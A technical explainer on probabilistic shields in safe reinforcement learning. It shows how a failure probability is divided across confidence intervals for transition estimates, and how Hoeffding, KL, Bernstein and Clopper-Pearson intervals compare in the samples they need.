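# Dividing a failure probability across state-action pairs, and what it costs a shielded agent

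## From an unknown environment to a shield

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward in its environment. In some environments, an error can wreck a drone or injure a person. A shield restricts the agent to actions that look safe enough according to a model of the environment. The model consists largely of probabilities, such as how likely a gust is to push the drone off course. Engineers rarely know these probabilities beforehand, so they estimate them from samples, and every estimate has some error. A confidence interval expresses this possible error as a range that contains the true value with a stated probability. A model with a thousand estimates needs a thousand intervals, and a single failure probability, δ, limits the chance that any of them misses its true value. How δ is divided among the intervals affects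 their widths, and wider intervals make the shield block more harmless actions.

### States, actions and risk on a slippery grid

The usual model for such problems is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of actions, a reward for each step, a transition function T, and a set of states, including a starting state. T(s, a, s′) is the probability that the environment moves to state s′ when the agent takes action a in state s. For fixed s and a, these probabilities add up to 1, and they do not depend on earlier events. A state and an action available in it form a state-action pair, and each pair has its own probability distribution over next states.

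As an example, an agent crosses a grid with two rows and three columns, with a pit along the lower edge. The agent starts in the upper left cell, A1, and has to reach the third column, where the run ends safely. The other cells in the first two columns are A2 in the upper row and B1 and B2 in the lower row. The agent can try to move right in all four cells, and in B1 and B2 it can also try to move up. A move succeeds with probability 0.96. Otherwise the agent slips down one cell, or into the pit if it was in the lower row. This gives six state-action pairs with two successors each.

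A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state, possibly at random. Once one fixes the policy, the MDP determines the probability that the agent ever enters an unsafe state, here the pit. For safety the interesting number is the lowest such probability that any policy achieves from a state s; call it ρ(s). It equals 1 in the pit and 0 in the third column, and everywhere else

ρ(s) = min over a of Σ T(s, a, s′) · ρ(s′), with the sum running over the successors s′.

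The sum is the risk of the pair (s, a), which is the probability of ending in the pit if the agent takes a now and afterwards acts as safely as it can. From B2, moving right has a risk of 0.04. From A2, the agent would have to slip twice in a row, so the risk is 0.04 × 0.04 = 0.0016. From B1, moving right exposes the agent to the pit once now and, if it does not slip, once more in B2, for a total risk of 0.04 + 0.96 × 0.04 = 0.0784. Moving up from B1 exposes it once and then puts it on the upper row, for a total risk of 0.0431.

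A shield turns these numbers into a list of allowed actions for each state. The risk threshold θ is the largest probability of reaching an unsafe state that the shield allows. With θ set to 0.05, the list for B1 contains only "up", while every other cell keeps all its actions. The agent chooses freely from the list, using what it has learned about reward. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025), an introduction for general computer scientists, calls this arrangement pre-shielding. In post-shielding, the agent chooses first and the shield replaces the choice if it is unsafe.

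### Where shields came from

Bloem and others first proposed shields in 2015, as attachments that enforce safety properties while a reactive system runs. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017; published at AAAI in 2018) brought the idea to reinforcement learning. Its shield gives absolute safety. The method computes the shield from a formal safety specification and a coarse abstraction of the environment, by solving a game in which the environment may make any move the abstraction permits. The shield keeps the agent in states from which it can avoid the unsafe ones whatever the environment does, and it interferes only when an action could take the agent out of those states. The designer doesn't have to estimate probabilities, but the shield can be too strict. On the slippery grid, every move in the lower row can end in the pit and every move in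 the upper row can end in the lower row, so an absolute shield finds no safe action even at the start.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2020) relaxed the requirement to safety with high probability. In its earlier version, *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018), the shield allows an action if its risk, multiplied by a factor between 0 and 1, does not exceed the risk of the safest action in that state. A factor of 0.5 would let the agent move right from B1 (0.5 × 0.0784 is less than 0.0431), but a factor of 0.6 would block that move. Jansen and colleagues call this strictness factor δ, which is unrelated to the δ of confidence intervals. The shields discussed below use the fixed threshold θ instead.

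Jansen and colleagues estimated their probabilities by observing the other moving agents and dividing the count of each move by the total. The shield then uses these estimates as if they were exact. Könighofer and colleagues stress that a shield's guarantee holds only relative to its model, and a model built from such estimates is almost certainly slightly wrong.

### Why frequencies alone give no guarantee

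A small estimation error can make a shield allow a dangerous action. Suppose an action leads to an unsafe state with probability 0.08 and to safety otherwise, so that a shield with θ = 0.05 should block it. Thirty attempts produce no accidents with probability 0.082 and exactly one with probability 0.214. The observed frequency is then 0 or 0.033, both below the threshold, so the shield would wrongly allow the action in close to 30% of samples of this size. The minimum in the formula for ρ makes the problem worse because it selects the action with the lowest estimated risk, which is often one whose sample happened to contain unusually few accidents.

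More data reduces the problem, but the frequency alone doesn't show whether there is enough data, since 0 accidents in 30 attempts and 0 in 30,000 give the same estimate. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) compares shields built on plain frequencies with shields built on intervals, using two variants each of three simulated environments and 10 to 20,000 samples per state-action pair. At small to moderate sample sizes, the frequency-based shields often fell short of the required safety, while the interval-based shields met it. The evaluation was small, with 15 episodes per configuration and three random seeds, so a single unsafe episode changes the measured safety of one run by almost seven percentage points. Still, the difference is in the direction the arithmetic predicts.

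### From counts to a list of allowed actions

The remedy is to carry the uncertainty through the whole computation. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, do so for an agent that learns from a fixed dataset, and their steps are typical of the field:

1. Count how often each state-action pair occurs in the data and how often each successor follows it.
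2. Put a confidence interval around each estimated probability, wide for pairs with few samples and narrow for pairs with many.
3. Collect the intervals into an interval MDP, a model with the same states and actions in which each possible transition has a range [l, u] in place of a single number.
4. Compute for each pair the worst-case risk, the highest probability of reaching an unsafe state under any transition probabilities the intervals allow, when the agent then acts as safely as it can.
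5. Block every action whose worst-case risk exceeds θ.

An interval MDP represents a family of ordinary MDPs, one for each way of choosing probabilities from the ranges so that they add up to 1 for each state-action pair. Impossible transitions keep a probability of exactly 0, so Galesloot and colleagues assume that the graph is known, meaning that one knows which transitions are possible but not how likely they are.

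Suppose the agent on the grid makes 400 attempts to move right from B2 and slips 16 times. The observed frequency is 0.04, which is the true slip probability. A 99% confidence interval runs from about 0.02 to about 0.07, so the family contains an MDP in which the agent slips with probability 0.07, and the shield blocks the move. If the shield also blocks "up" from B2, the list of allowed actions for that cell is empty and the designer needs a fallback. In that case, *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) allows the actions whose risk is within a margin, 0.01 by default, of the safest action's risk. The agent can then keep moving, but these actions no longer satisfy θ.

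### What "with probability at least 1 − δ" promises

The confidence budget δ is the maximum probability, fixed in advance, that at least one interval in the whole model misses the true value. Galesloot and colleagues state the guarantee as Pr(M* ∈ M̂) ≥ 1 − δ, where M* is the true MDP and M̂ the interval MDP. M* is unknown but fixed, while M̂ is random because its intervals depend on the samples drawn. If a hundred laboratories each collected their own data from the same environment and built interval MDPs with δ = 0.1, we should expect at least ninety of the models to contain the true probabilities. Once a laboratory has its data, its model either contains the true probabilities or does not, and no calculation on those data can tell which. Galesloot and colleagues word their theorem about shields as holding "conditioned on a dataset". Read strictly, that is too strong, because the inequality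 behind it concerns samples that nobody has drawn yet.

The guarantee covers the whole model at once, so it extends to anything computed from the model with no further loss of confidence. If every interval contains its true value, then M* belongs to the family, no true risk exceeds the corresponding worst-case risk, and every action that passes the test against θ also meets that threshold in the real environment. This holds for all states and actions together, however many the shield lists and however often the agent consults it. It does not automatically hold across models rebuilt from new data. Brorholt and colleagues, whose agent gathers data as it learns, recompute the model and shield every 1,000 episodes by default. Their interval estimator with a statistical guarantee divides δ among the transitions but not among the successive rebuilds, so the guarantee applies at best to each rebuilt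 model separately.

The threshold θ concerns a different source of chance, the environment itself. Someone who knew every transition probability exactly could set δ to zero but would still need θ, because the agent would still sometimes slip. More data narrows the intervals but changes neither δ nor θ. If the agent takes an allowed action and then follows the safest policy for the interval MDP, δ and θ together bound the probability of an unsafe ending. With δ = 0.1 and θ = 0.05, that probability, over both the draw of the data and the run, is at most 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.145. In up to a tenth of draws, the intervals miss a true transition probability and there is no guarantee, and in the others the risk is at most 0.05.

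The condition about the safest policy matters because θ limits the lowest risk the agent can still achieve after an action, and the agent may not go on to act that safely. Könighofer and colleagues give an example with four decisions in a row, each between a harmless action and one that fails with probability 0.1, where total risk should stay at or below 0.1. This kind of shield allows the risky action every time, because the agent could still choose only harmless actions afterwards. An agent that always takes the risky action fails with probability 1 − 0.9⁴, about 0.34. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues fix this by carrying a violation budget through the run, which is an amount of risk that risky choices use up and is separate from the confidence budget.

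*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) proves that even when the transition probabilities are known exactly, a shield cannot in general both bound the total risk and allow every safe policy. In its counterexample, a fair coin sends the agent to one of two states, each of which offers a fatal action, and the tolerated risk is 0.5. A policy that takes the fatal action in only one of the states is safe, whichever state that is. But a shield that allows both of these policies also allows the policy that takes the fatal action in both states, under which the agent always dies. Measuring how much blocking uncertainty adds therefore requires comparing a shield built from data with one built in the same way from the true probabilities.

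### The running case and the two costs of caution

The running example is an environment with 1,000 state-action pairs. Each pair has two successors, the intended move and a slip, as on the grid. Their probabilities add up to 1, so only one per pair must be estimated and covered by an interval, and K, the number of such probabilities, is 1,000. The confidence budget is δ = 0.1 and the risk threshold is θ = 0.05, as in the experiments of Brorholt and colleagues. The example's size falls within the range of the benchmarks used by Galesloot and colleagues, from a river with 26 states and five actions to a Pac-Man maze with about 118,000 states and four actions. The probability that at least one of the 1,000 intervals misses its true value may be at most 0.1. The usual way to ensure this is to let each interval miss with probability at most δ_i, its share of the budget. By the union bound, the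 probability of at least one miss is then at most the sum of these shares.

Such caution has drawbacks even when every interval is correct. The most obvious is that the shield becomes less permissive, leaving the agent fewer actions to choose from. Brorholt and colleagues give the example of an action whose risk lies between 10% and 30% when the application tolerates 20%. The shield blocks the action, which is right if the true risk is 28%, but if it is 12%, the agent loses a safe option for lack of data. They point out that the shield cannot distinguish actions known to be risky from poorly estimated ones using the upper bound alone. In one slippery Pac-Man variant with very few samples, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues could not construct any interval-based shield that met the threshold.

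A shield can also reduce the agent's reward, and the number of blocked actions is a poor guide to how much. Reward is unaffected if the shield blocks hundreds of actions in states that the agent would never visit, but it can fall if the shield blocks one move that the short route to the goal depends on. An agent that collects its own data can also get stuck, because it never tries a blocked action and so never gathers the samples that would narrow the interval that caused the block. Brorholt and colleagues avoid this by letting the agent ignore the shield in the 5% of steps it spends on random exploration, which leaves it unprotected during those steps.

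## Dividing one failure probability among many estimates

An interval that misses its true value with probability 0.1 may be acceptable on its own, but a model built from a thousand of them is not. If the misses are independent, 100 of the intervals are wrong on average, and the probability that all of them are right is 0.9¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁶. Each interval therefore needs a much smaller failure probability than the model as a whole, and the union bound gives one that is always small enough.

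### The union bound and the standard recipe

Let E_i be the event that interval i misses its true value, and count how many of these events happen. If at least one happens, the count is at least 1, so the probability of at least one miss cannot exceed the expected count, which is the sum of the separate probabilities:

Pr(E₁ or E₂ or … or E_K) ≤ Pr(E₁) + Pr(E₂) + … + Pr(E_K) ≤ δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δ_K.

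The shares therefore only need to add up to δ, however the errors depend on one another. Usually they are equal, δ_i = δ/K, with one interval per unknown probability. In the running example, each interval gets a share of 0.1/1,000 = 0.0001, making it a 99.99% interval. All the intervals then simultaneously contain their true probabilities with probability at least 0.9.

*PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games* (Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger, 2019) uses this recipe to estimate how likely an unknown system is to reach a goal state, and later papers take its method as the baseline. The algorithm simulates the system, counts the successors of each state-action pair, and subtracts a margin from every observed frequency to get a lower bound on each transition's probability. The remaining probability could belong to any outcome, so the algorithm assigns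 it to the best one when computing the upper end of the estimate and to the worst one when computing the lower end.

In their toy example, an action leads to the goal or to a dead end with probability 0.5 each. After five attempts, one of which reached the goal and four the dead end, the margin at an error probability of 0.1 is 0.48. The probability of the dead end is then at least 0.8 − 0.48 = 0.32, so the chance of reaching the goal is at most 0.68. This bound is weak, but it needs only five samples. An algorithm that Brázdil and others published in 2014, which estimates the value of each action directly without building a model, would need more than a billion steps in the same example before its first update.

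Intervals with equal shares of the failure probability can differ in width. In the slippery grid, an agent that starts in cell A1 tries the actions there in every run but reaches B2 only after a slip, so the interval for B2 is wider.

### The price is logarithmic

Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent observations is likely to stray from its expected value, gives each interval the width

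c = √( ln(2K/δ) / (2n) ),

where n is the number of samples of the pair. K appears only inside a logarithm, and the square root dampens its effect further. With δ = 0.1 the formula gives these values:

| K | Share δ/K | Width at n = 1,000 | Samples per pair for a width of 0.070 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.039 | 302 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.051 | 535 |
| 1,000 | 0.0001 | 0.070 | 1,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.000001 | 0.085 | 1,465 |
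| 250,000 | 0.0000004 | 0.088 | 1,558 |

Covering a thousand probabilities at once takes 3.3 times as many samples per pair as covering one. Going from a thousand to a hundred thousand takes less than 50% more. Each tenfold increase in K adds ln 10 ≈ 2.3 to the logarithm. The logarithm is 9.9 in the running case, so a tenfold increase from there requires 23% more samples for the same width.

The formula depends on K and δ only through the ratio K/δ, so lowering δ from 0.1 to 0.01 requires the same 23% increase in samples. Raising δ does little to narrow the intervals. Doubling it to 0.2 reduces the number of samples needed by 7%, whereas halving the interval width requires four times as many.

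The logarithm applies to the number of samples each pair needs. Every additional pair also needs its own samples, so an environment with 100,000 pairs takes about 147 times as many samples in total as one with 1,000. A factor of 100 comes from the number of pairs and only a factor of 1.47 from dividing δ more finely.

### What determines K when the graph is known

With a known graph, K is at most the number of possible transitions. *What Are the Odds?* (Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft, 2024) describes splitting the failure probability equally over all transitions, combined with Hoeffding's inequality, as the state of the art, and points out that this includes more intervals than necessary. A state-action pair with a single successor needs no interval, since the probability is 1. A pair with two successors, as in the running case, needs only one, because an interval for one probability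 gives an equally wide interval for the other, and either both contain their true probabilities or neither does.

Giving each of the 2,000 possible transitions in the running case its own share of the failure probability would require 7% more samples. Meggendorfer and colleagues measured similar sample savings on a set of benchmark models, 5% on average and 9% at most.

The shortcut works only for two successors. With three successors, intervals of width c for the first two probabilities give the third an interval of width 2c, so the standard recipe estimates all three separately.

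### What changes when the graph is unknown

If the designer does not know which transitions are possible, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues set K to |S|²·|A|, one for each combination of a state, an action and a successor. Suppose the running example has 250 states with four actions each, which makes 1,000 state-action pairs. K is then 250,000, and reaching the same interval width takes about 1.56 times as many samples as when the transition graph is known.

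Most of that failure probability is wasted on transitions that cannot happen. Such a transition never appears in the data, so its interval starts at 0 and always contains the true value. Only the intervals for the 2,000 real transitions can miss, and the probability that any of them does is at most 0.0008, although the designer was prepared to accept 0.1. The designer does not know which 2,000 transitions are real, so cannot divide the 0.1 among them alone.

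Some of the waste disappears if every possible transition is assumed to have probability at least p_min. The transition probabilities of a pair add up to 1, so it has at most 1/p_min successors, and Ashok and colleagues use this bound to divide δ. With p_min = 0.01, each pair has at most 100 successors and K is at most 100,000, which lowers the factor from 1.56 to 1.47.

Such an assumption is also needed because no finite number of samples can prove that a transition is impossible. Its probability may just be very small. Suppose the agent stays in a charging dock once its task is done and has never fallen into the pit from there. The interval for the probability of that fall runs from 0 to slightly above 0. If the true probability is the upper value, then over unlimited time the agent falls with probability 1, so the worst-case risk of going to the dock is 1, however many hours without a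 fall the data contain. Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026) state more generally, in *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, that guarantees about unlimited time are impossible without knowledge of the graph or a lower bound such as p_min.

Once p_min is given, a designer can rule out absent transitions in two ways. The simpler one is to count. A transition with probability p_min or more stays unseen in n samples with probability at most (1 − p_min)ⁿ, so n has to be at least

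ln(δ_i) / ln(1 − p_min)

to push this below the share δ_i. Ashok and colleagues use this formula to decide whether a simulation has entered a region that it can never leave. Overlooking a transition is an additional way to fail, so it needs a budget of its own, and Kueffner and colleagues suggest setting aside, for example, half of δ.

With half of δ and p_min = 0.01, the running case needs 1,444 samples per pair to establish the graph. The other half is then divided among only 1,000 probabilities, which takes 7% more samples than dividing all of δ among them would. For a designer who already plans to collect several thousand samples per pair, this takes far fewer samples than dividing δ among 250,000 conceivable transitions.

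The other way to check that every successor has been seen, which Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use, is to add up the lower bounds of the successors seen so far. If the sum exceeds 1 − p_min, no other successor can exist. The test uses no additional failure probability because it relies on intervals the designer has already computed, but those intervals must be narrow. With two successors the lower bounds add up to 1 − 2c, so c must be below p_min/2, or 0.005. With Hoeffding's width and a failure probability of 10⁻⁶ per bound, that takes about 276,000 samples per pair. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use an interval that is much narrower for rare events, but at a slip probability of 0.04 the test would still take tens of thousands of samples.

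If the graph is unknown, the uncertain probability could also lead to more states, and this can matter more than K. Suppose cells A2 and B2 of the slippery grid are part of the running environment, and that from each cell the agent tried to move right 1,000 times and slipped 40 times. If the graph is known, each slip probability is at most 0.04 + 0.070 = 0.11. The agent would have to slip twice to fall from A2, so the worst-case risk is about 0.012. If the graph is unknown, the data can't rule out a direct fall from A2 into the pit. This never happened in the 1,000 attempts, but the Hoeffding interval for its probability runs from 0 to 0.088, so a shield with θ = 0.05 blocks a move whose true risk is 0.0016.

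Experiments by Ashok and colleagues support this. They ran their algorithm for 30 minutes on 16 benchmarks and measured the gap between its lower and upper bounds on the probability of reaching the goal. When the algorithm knew the number of successors of each state-action pair, the gap fell below 0.01 on 15 benchmarks. When it knew only p_min, the gap fell below 0.1 on six benchmarks and stayed at 1 on five, where the bounds were uninformative.

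Kueffner and colleagues later found that the original code did not distribute the confidence budget properly, so the individual figures are somewhat uncertain. Still, a logarithm in K cannot explain a difference this large. Ashok and colleagues attribute it to two other effects of knowing the successors: the algorithm immediately detects regions without an exit, and it assigns leftover probability to the worst actual successor instead of the worst imaginable outcome.

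### How much the union bound gives away

The union bound is exact when no two misses can happen together, and loose when they overlap. Samples from different pairs are independent if the number of samples per pair is fixed in advance. In that case the probability that all intervals are right is the product of the separate probabilities, and with one interval per pair each may miss with probability

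1 − (1 − δ)^(1/K)

instead of δ/K. For the running case this is 0.00010535 instead of 0.0001. The larger share saves about half a percent of the samples, five in every thousand.

The gain stays small however large K is. For δ = 0.1 the corrected share is never more than 5.4% larger than δ/K, and a 5.4% change inside a logarithm has almost no effect. Meggendorfer and colleagues, who propose the correction, found that it reduced the number of samples on the same benchmark models by a factor between 1.00 and 1.01.

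The condition that sample sizes are fixed in advance is easy to violate. On the grid, an agent that plays many runs visits B2 often only if it slips often in A1, A2 or B1, so the amount of data in one cell depends on what happened in others. The union bound still holds, because it does not need independence. But Hoeffding's inequality, in the form above, assumes that n was chosen without looking at the outcomes, and a pair's own outcomes can affect how often the agent returns to it. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues avoid both problems by sampling every pair equally often in a simulator.

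Within a pair, the errors are always dependent because the successor counts add up to n, so overestimating one probability means underestimating at least one other. With two successors, the two errors are the same event, and the union bound would count it twice. With more successors, the errors overlap only partly and no simple product formula applies, so the usual method uses the union bound within the pair. If every pair in the running case had four successors, K would be 4,000 and the same width would require 14% more samples.

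All these losses are small compared with the slack in Hoeffding's inequality. For a slip probability of 0.04 and 1,000 samples, the inequality gives a width of 0.070, which is about eleven standard deviations of the observed frequency.

### Shields that are recomputed as data arrive

A shield that is rebuilt during learning, like that of Brorholt and colleagues, has a new chance to be wrong each time. Kueffner and colleagues consider the extreme case, in which an interval is recomputed after every sample with the full δ each time. They show that for the common types of interval, if δ is small enough, there are transition probabilities for which the interval is certain to miss the true value eventually. This happens because the observed frequency after n samples keeps deviating from the true value by amounts of order √(ln ln n / n), while the interval shrinks like 1/√n. They find this mistake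 in the correctness proofs of six earlier methods. They also report that they could not reliably make the implementations that use Hoeffding's intervals fail, because those intervals are so wide.

The straightforward fix is to divide δ among the repeated computations as well. Ashok and colleagues assign δ/2 to the first computation, δ/4 to the second and so on, so the total stays within δ however often they repeat. In the running case, the tenth shield built this way needs 1.7 times as many samples for the same width as a shield built only once, and the hundredth needs 8 times as many. If the i-th shield's failure probability is instead proportional to 1/i², the factors are 1.5 and 2.0. Halving has a worse problem when the shield is rebuilt at regular intervals. Kueffner and colleagues prove that the widths then never shrink to zero, because each new batch of data only offsets the next cut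 in the failure probability.

They recommend confidence sequences, which are intervals that hold at every sample count simultaneously for a single δ. The designer divides δ among the pairs once and can then recompute the shield after any sample, even if the number of samples was not fixed beforehand. They compared how many samples 20 methods needed to reach a given precision on 16 benchmark models. On average, their best confidence sequence needed 1.3 times as many samples as the best method on each model, and the 2019 method, which they reimplemented with its error corrected, needed 50 times as many.

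That factor overstates the effect of repeated computation, since the 2019 method also uses Hoeffding's width and waits much longer between computations. Among methods that use Hoeffding's inequality and differ less in other respects, the halving schedule scored 22, the 1/i² schedule 6.8 and a confidence sequence 2.2. Even here, the last figure is partly due to an algorithm that updates its estimates while it samples. In a separate test on single distributions, the best confidence sequences came close to an interval that uses the entire failure probability at one moment, so a well-designed method loses little by allowing recomputation at any time.

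## How wide the interval is for a single transition probability

Hoeffding's inequality is much looser than the union bound. A designer can remove most of this looseness by computing a different interval from the same data and the same share δ_i of the failure probability. The agent takes an action n times and slips k times, and each attempt slips independently with the same unknown probability p. The observed frequency is p̂ = k/n. The designer wants an interval that fails to contain p with probability at most δ_i, whatever p is.

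In this test case, an action leads into the pit if the agent slips and to safety if it doesn't, so its risk equals its slip probability. The agent has slipped in 2% of its attempts, and the shield allows the action once the upper end of the interval is at or below the threshold θ = 0.05. The number of attempts needed, at the running share of δ_i = 0.0001, depends on the type of interval. Each type allots half of the share, 0.00005, to each end, so nearly every formula contains L = ln(2/δ_i) = 9.90.

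### Hoeffding's inequality

Okamoto proved in 1959 that the frequency of a coin exceeds its true probability by c or more with probability at most exp(−2nc²). The same limit holds for falling short by c or more. Hoeffding extended the result in 1963 to averages of any independent quantities with a bounded range. Setting the limit equal to δ_i/2 and solving for c gives the width

c = √(L/(2n)).

In the test case c may be at most 0.03, so n has to be at least 9.90/(2 × 0.03²), or about 5,500.

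This width does not depend on the number of slips. For the same n, a transition with p = 0.02 gets an interval as wide as one with p = 0.5, although the standard deviation of p̂, √(p(1 − p)/n), is 3.6 times smaller.

The amount of failure probability this wastes can be calculated exactly. *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2024) describes the method. For a fixed number of attempts n and slip probability p, compute the interval that each of the n + 1 possible numbers of slips would produce, then add up the probabilities of those whose interval misses p. For 1,000 attempts and a slip probability of 0.04, the Hoeffding interval misses only if the agent slips at least 111 times instead of the expected 40. The probability of that is about 2 × 10⁻²¹, far below the 10⁻⁴ that the designer set aside for this interval.

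The inequality is still common. Budde and colleagues surveyed the default methods of tools that estimate probabilities by simulation. Of the eight that handle a fixed number of runs, five default to a method with a valid guarantee, and three of those five use Okamoto's bound.

### The KL interval

A better interval comes from an intermediate step in the proof of Hoeffding's inequality. Suppose the true slip probability were q, larger than the observed p̂. How likely would it be to see k slips or fewer? Let X be the number of slips. For any t > 0, the event X ≤ k is the same as e^(−tX) ≥ e^(−tk). A positive quantity reaches a given level with probability at most its mean divided by that level (Markov's inequality), so

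Pr(X ≤ k) ≤ e^(tk) · (1 − q + q·e^(−t))ⁿ.

This holds for every t, and the value of t that makes the right side smallest turns it into Chernoff's bound,

Pr(X ≤ k) ≤ exp(−n · kl(p̂, q)), where kl(p̂, q) = p̂ ln(p̂/q) + (1 − p̂) ln((1 − p̂)/(1 − q)).

The function kl is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between two coins. It is zero if they have the same probability and grows as the two move apart. The KL interval consists of all q that the data do not contradict too strongly:

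{q : n · kl(p̂, q) ≤ L}.

The interval misses the true p on a given side only if the number of slips falls in the corresponding tail, which has probability at most e^(−L) = δ_i/2 by Chernoff's bound. The interval's two ends have no closed formula, but a program finds them by bisection in a few steps.

For the test case, kl(0.02, 0.05) is 0.01214, so the upper end of the interval is at 0.05 when n = 9.90/0.01214, or about 820. This is less than a sixth of the number Hoeffding's inequality requires.

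The KL interval always lies inside the Hoeffding interval because of Pinsker's inequality, kl(p̂, q) ≥ 2(q − p̂)². Any q that satisfies n · kl(p̂, q) ≤ L therefore also satisfies 2n(q − p̂)² ≤ L, which puts it in the Hoeffding interval. Pinsker's inequality holds because kl(p̂, q) grows at the rate |q − p̂|/(q(1 − q)) as q moves away from p̂. Since q(1 − q) is at most 1/4, this rate is at least 4|q − p̂|, and integrating from p̂ to q gives 2(q − p̂)². Hoeffding's inequality loses information by replacing q(1 − q) with 1/4.

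The step replaces the variance q(1 − q) by its maximum, 1/4. This loses almost nothing for a fair coin, but for a slip probability of 0.05 the variance is 0.0475, so the step overstates it by a factor of about five. With many samples, the KL interval's width is close to √(2p(1 − p)L/n), which is Hoeffding's width multiplied by 2√(p(1 − p)). That multiplier is 1 for a fair coin and 0.28 for p = 0.02.

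### Bernstein's inequality and its empirical version

Bernstein's inequality, from 1924, uses the variance σ² directly. With probability at least 1 − δ_i/2, the true probability exceeds the frequency by no more than

√(2σ²L/n) + L/(3n).

The derivation starts like Chernoff's, but bounds the average of the exponential using the variance and the largest possible deviation of a single observation. The first term shrinks like 1/√n and dominates when n is large. The second shrinks like 1/n and accounts for rare large deviations, which can occur even when the variance is small.

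A designer who doesn't know p doesn't know σ² either. Maurer and Pontil solved this in 2009 with an inequality that uses the sample variance V, which for a coin is p̂(1 − p̂) · n/(n − 1). Because V is itself an estimate, they spend half of the failure probability on the chance that V is too small. For one side of an interval with total share δ_i, the result is

√(2V·ln(4/δ_i)/n) + 7·ln(4/δ_i)/(3(n − 1)).

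The factor in the second term grows from 1/3 to 7/3 to allow for the error in V. In the test case ln(4/δ_i) is 10.6, and the upper end reaches 0.05 at about 1,700 attempts. That is less than a third of the number needed with Hoeffding's inequality and twice the number needed with the KL interval.

A slip either happens or doesn't, so its variance follows from its probability and doesn't need to be estimated. To test whether q = 0.05 belongs in the interval, we assume the slip probability is 0.05, which makes the variance exactly 0.0475, and calculate how unlikely the data would be. Bernstein's original inequality then excludes 0.05 after about 1,260 attempts. The KL interval needs fewer because it only has to hold for yes-or-no outcomes, while Bernstein's inequality holds for every bounded quantity with that variance.

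### Clopper-Pearson: the exact tails

Chernoff's bound is an upper limit on a probability that a computer can calculate directly. The interval that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934 uses the probability itself. Its upper end u is the slip probability at which k or fewer slips in n attempts would have probability exactly δ_i/2, and its lower end is the slip probability at which k or more slips would have that probability. Statistical libraries compute u as the (1 − δ_i/2)-quantile of Beta(k + 1, n − k) and the lower end as the δ_i/2-quantile of Beta(k, n − k + 1). If there were no slips, the lower end is 0.

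If the true slip probability is 0.05, the probability of 13 or fewer slips in 650 attempts is 0.000066, just above the permitted 0.00005. The probability of 14 or fewer in 700 attempts is 0.000035. Interpolating between these gives about 670 attempts for the test case, which is an eighth of the number needed with Hoeffding's inequality and 18% fewer than with the KL interval.

For the same share δ_i, the Clopper-Pearson interval always lies inside the KL interval, which lies inside the Hoeffding interval by Pinsker's inequality. At the KL interval's upper end, Chernoff's bound on the probability of k or fewer slips equals δ_i/2. The actual probability is no larger than the bound and falls as q rises, so it must reach δ_i/2 at or before that point. The same argument with slips and successes exchanged covers the lower ends.

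If a rule never gives a smaller upper end for more slips, it cannot place that end below Clopper and Pearson's and still keep the failure probability on that side to δ_i/2. Suppose it gives an upper end below their value u for some number of slips k, and the true probability p lies between the two. Whenever the agent slips k times or fewer, the rule's upper end is below p, so the interval misses p. Because p is smaller than u, this happens with probability greater than δ_i/2.

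In the test case only the upper end of the interval matters, because slipping is the worse outcome and the worst-case risk uses the largest slip probability that the interval allows. A designer who knows this before seeing the data can assign the interval's whole share of the failure probability to the upper end, which reduces the number of attempts from about 670 to about 620. If it isn't clear beforehand which outcome is worse, both ends need part of the share. More elaborate intervals, such as those of Blyth, Still and Casella, slightly reduce the total width. Meggendorfer and colleagues left them out of their comparison because they are complicated to compute and differ little from Clopper-Pearson.

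Because the number of slips is a whole number, the Clopper-Pearson interval's failure probability is below its share. For 1,000 attempts and a slip probability of 0.04, the interval excludes the true value when the agent slips at most 17 times or at least 67 times. This happens with probability 0.000067, which is below the share of 0.0001.

Some methods indirectly compute a Clopper-Pearson interval that is wider than necessary. Badings and others proposed one such method in 2023 for controlling systems with unknown noise, using results from optimization under random constraints. Meggendorfer and colleagues proved that it gives the Clopper-Pearson interval for the share δ_i/n instead of δ_i. In the test case, the extra division by n raises the number of attempts needed from about 670 to about 1,230.

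### When nothing has gone wrong yet

The gap between the methods is widest when the agent has never slipped. The probability of no slips in n attempts is (1 − q)ⁿ, so the exact upper end is

u = 1 − (δ_i/2)^(1/n) ≈ L/n.

When none of n attempts slips, the exact interval's upper end shrinks like 1/n, whereas Hoeffding's is still √(L/(2n)). After 1,000 such attempts, the exact upper end is 0.0099 and Hoeffding's is 0.070. After 10,000, they are 0.00099 and 0.022. To get an upper end of 0.05, the designer needs 194 attempts without a slip for the exact interval and 1,981 for Hoeffding's.

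When p̂ = 0, the KL interval has the same upper end as Clopper-Pearson, because kl(0, q) = −ln(1 − q) and Chernoff's bound equals the exact probability (1 − q)ⁿ. The empirical Bernstein interval also shrinks like 1/n, since the sample variance is zero and only the second term remains, but that term is about 24.7/n, compared with 9.9/n for the other two.

This matters most when the graph is unknown. On the slippery grid, the direct fall from A2 into the pit never happened, but its Hoeffding interval ran up to 0.088 and blocked a harmless move. With the same data and the same share of 0.0000004, the exact interval ends at 0.015, so this fall alone no longer pushes the move over θ = 0.05.

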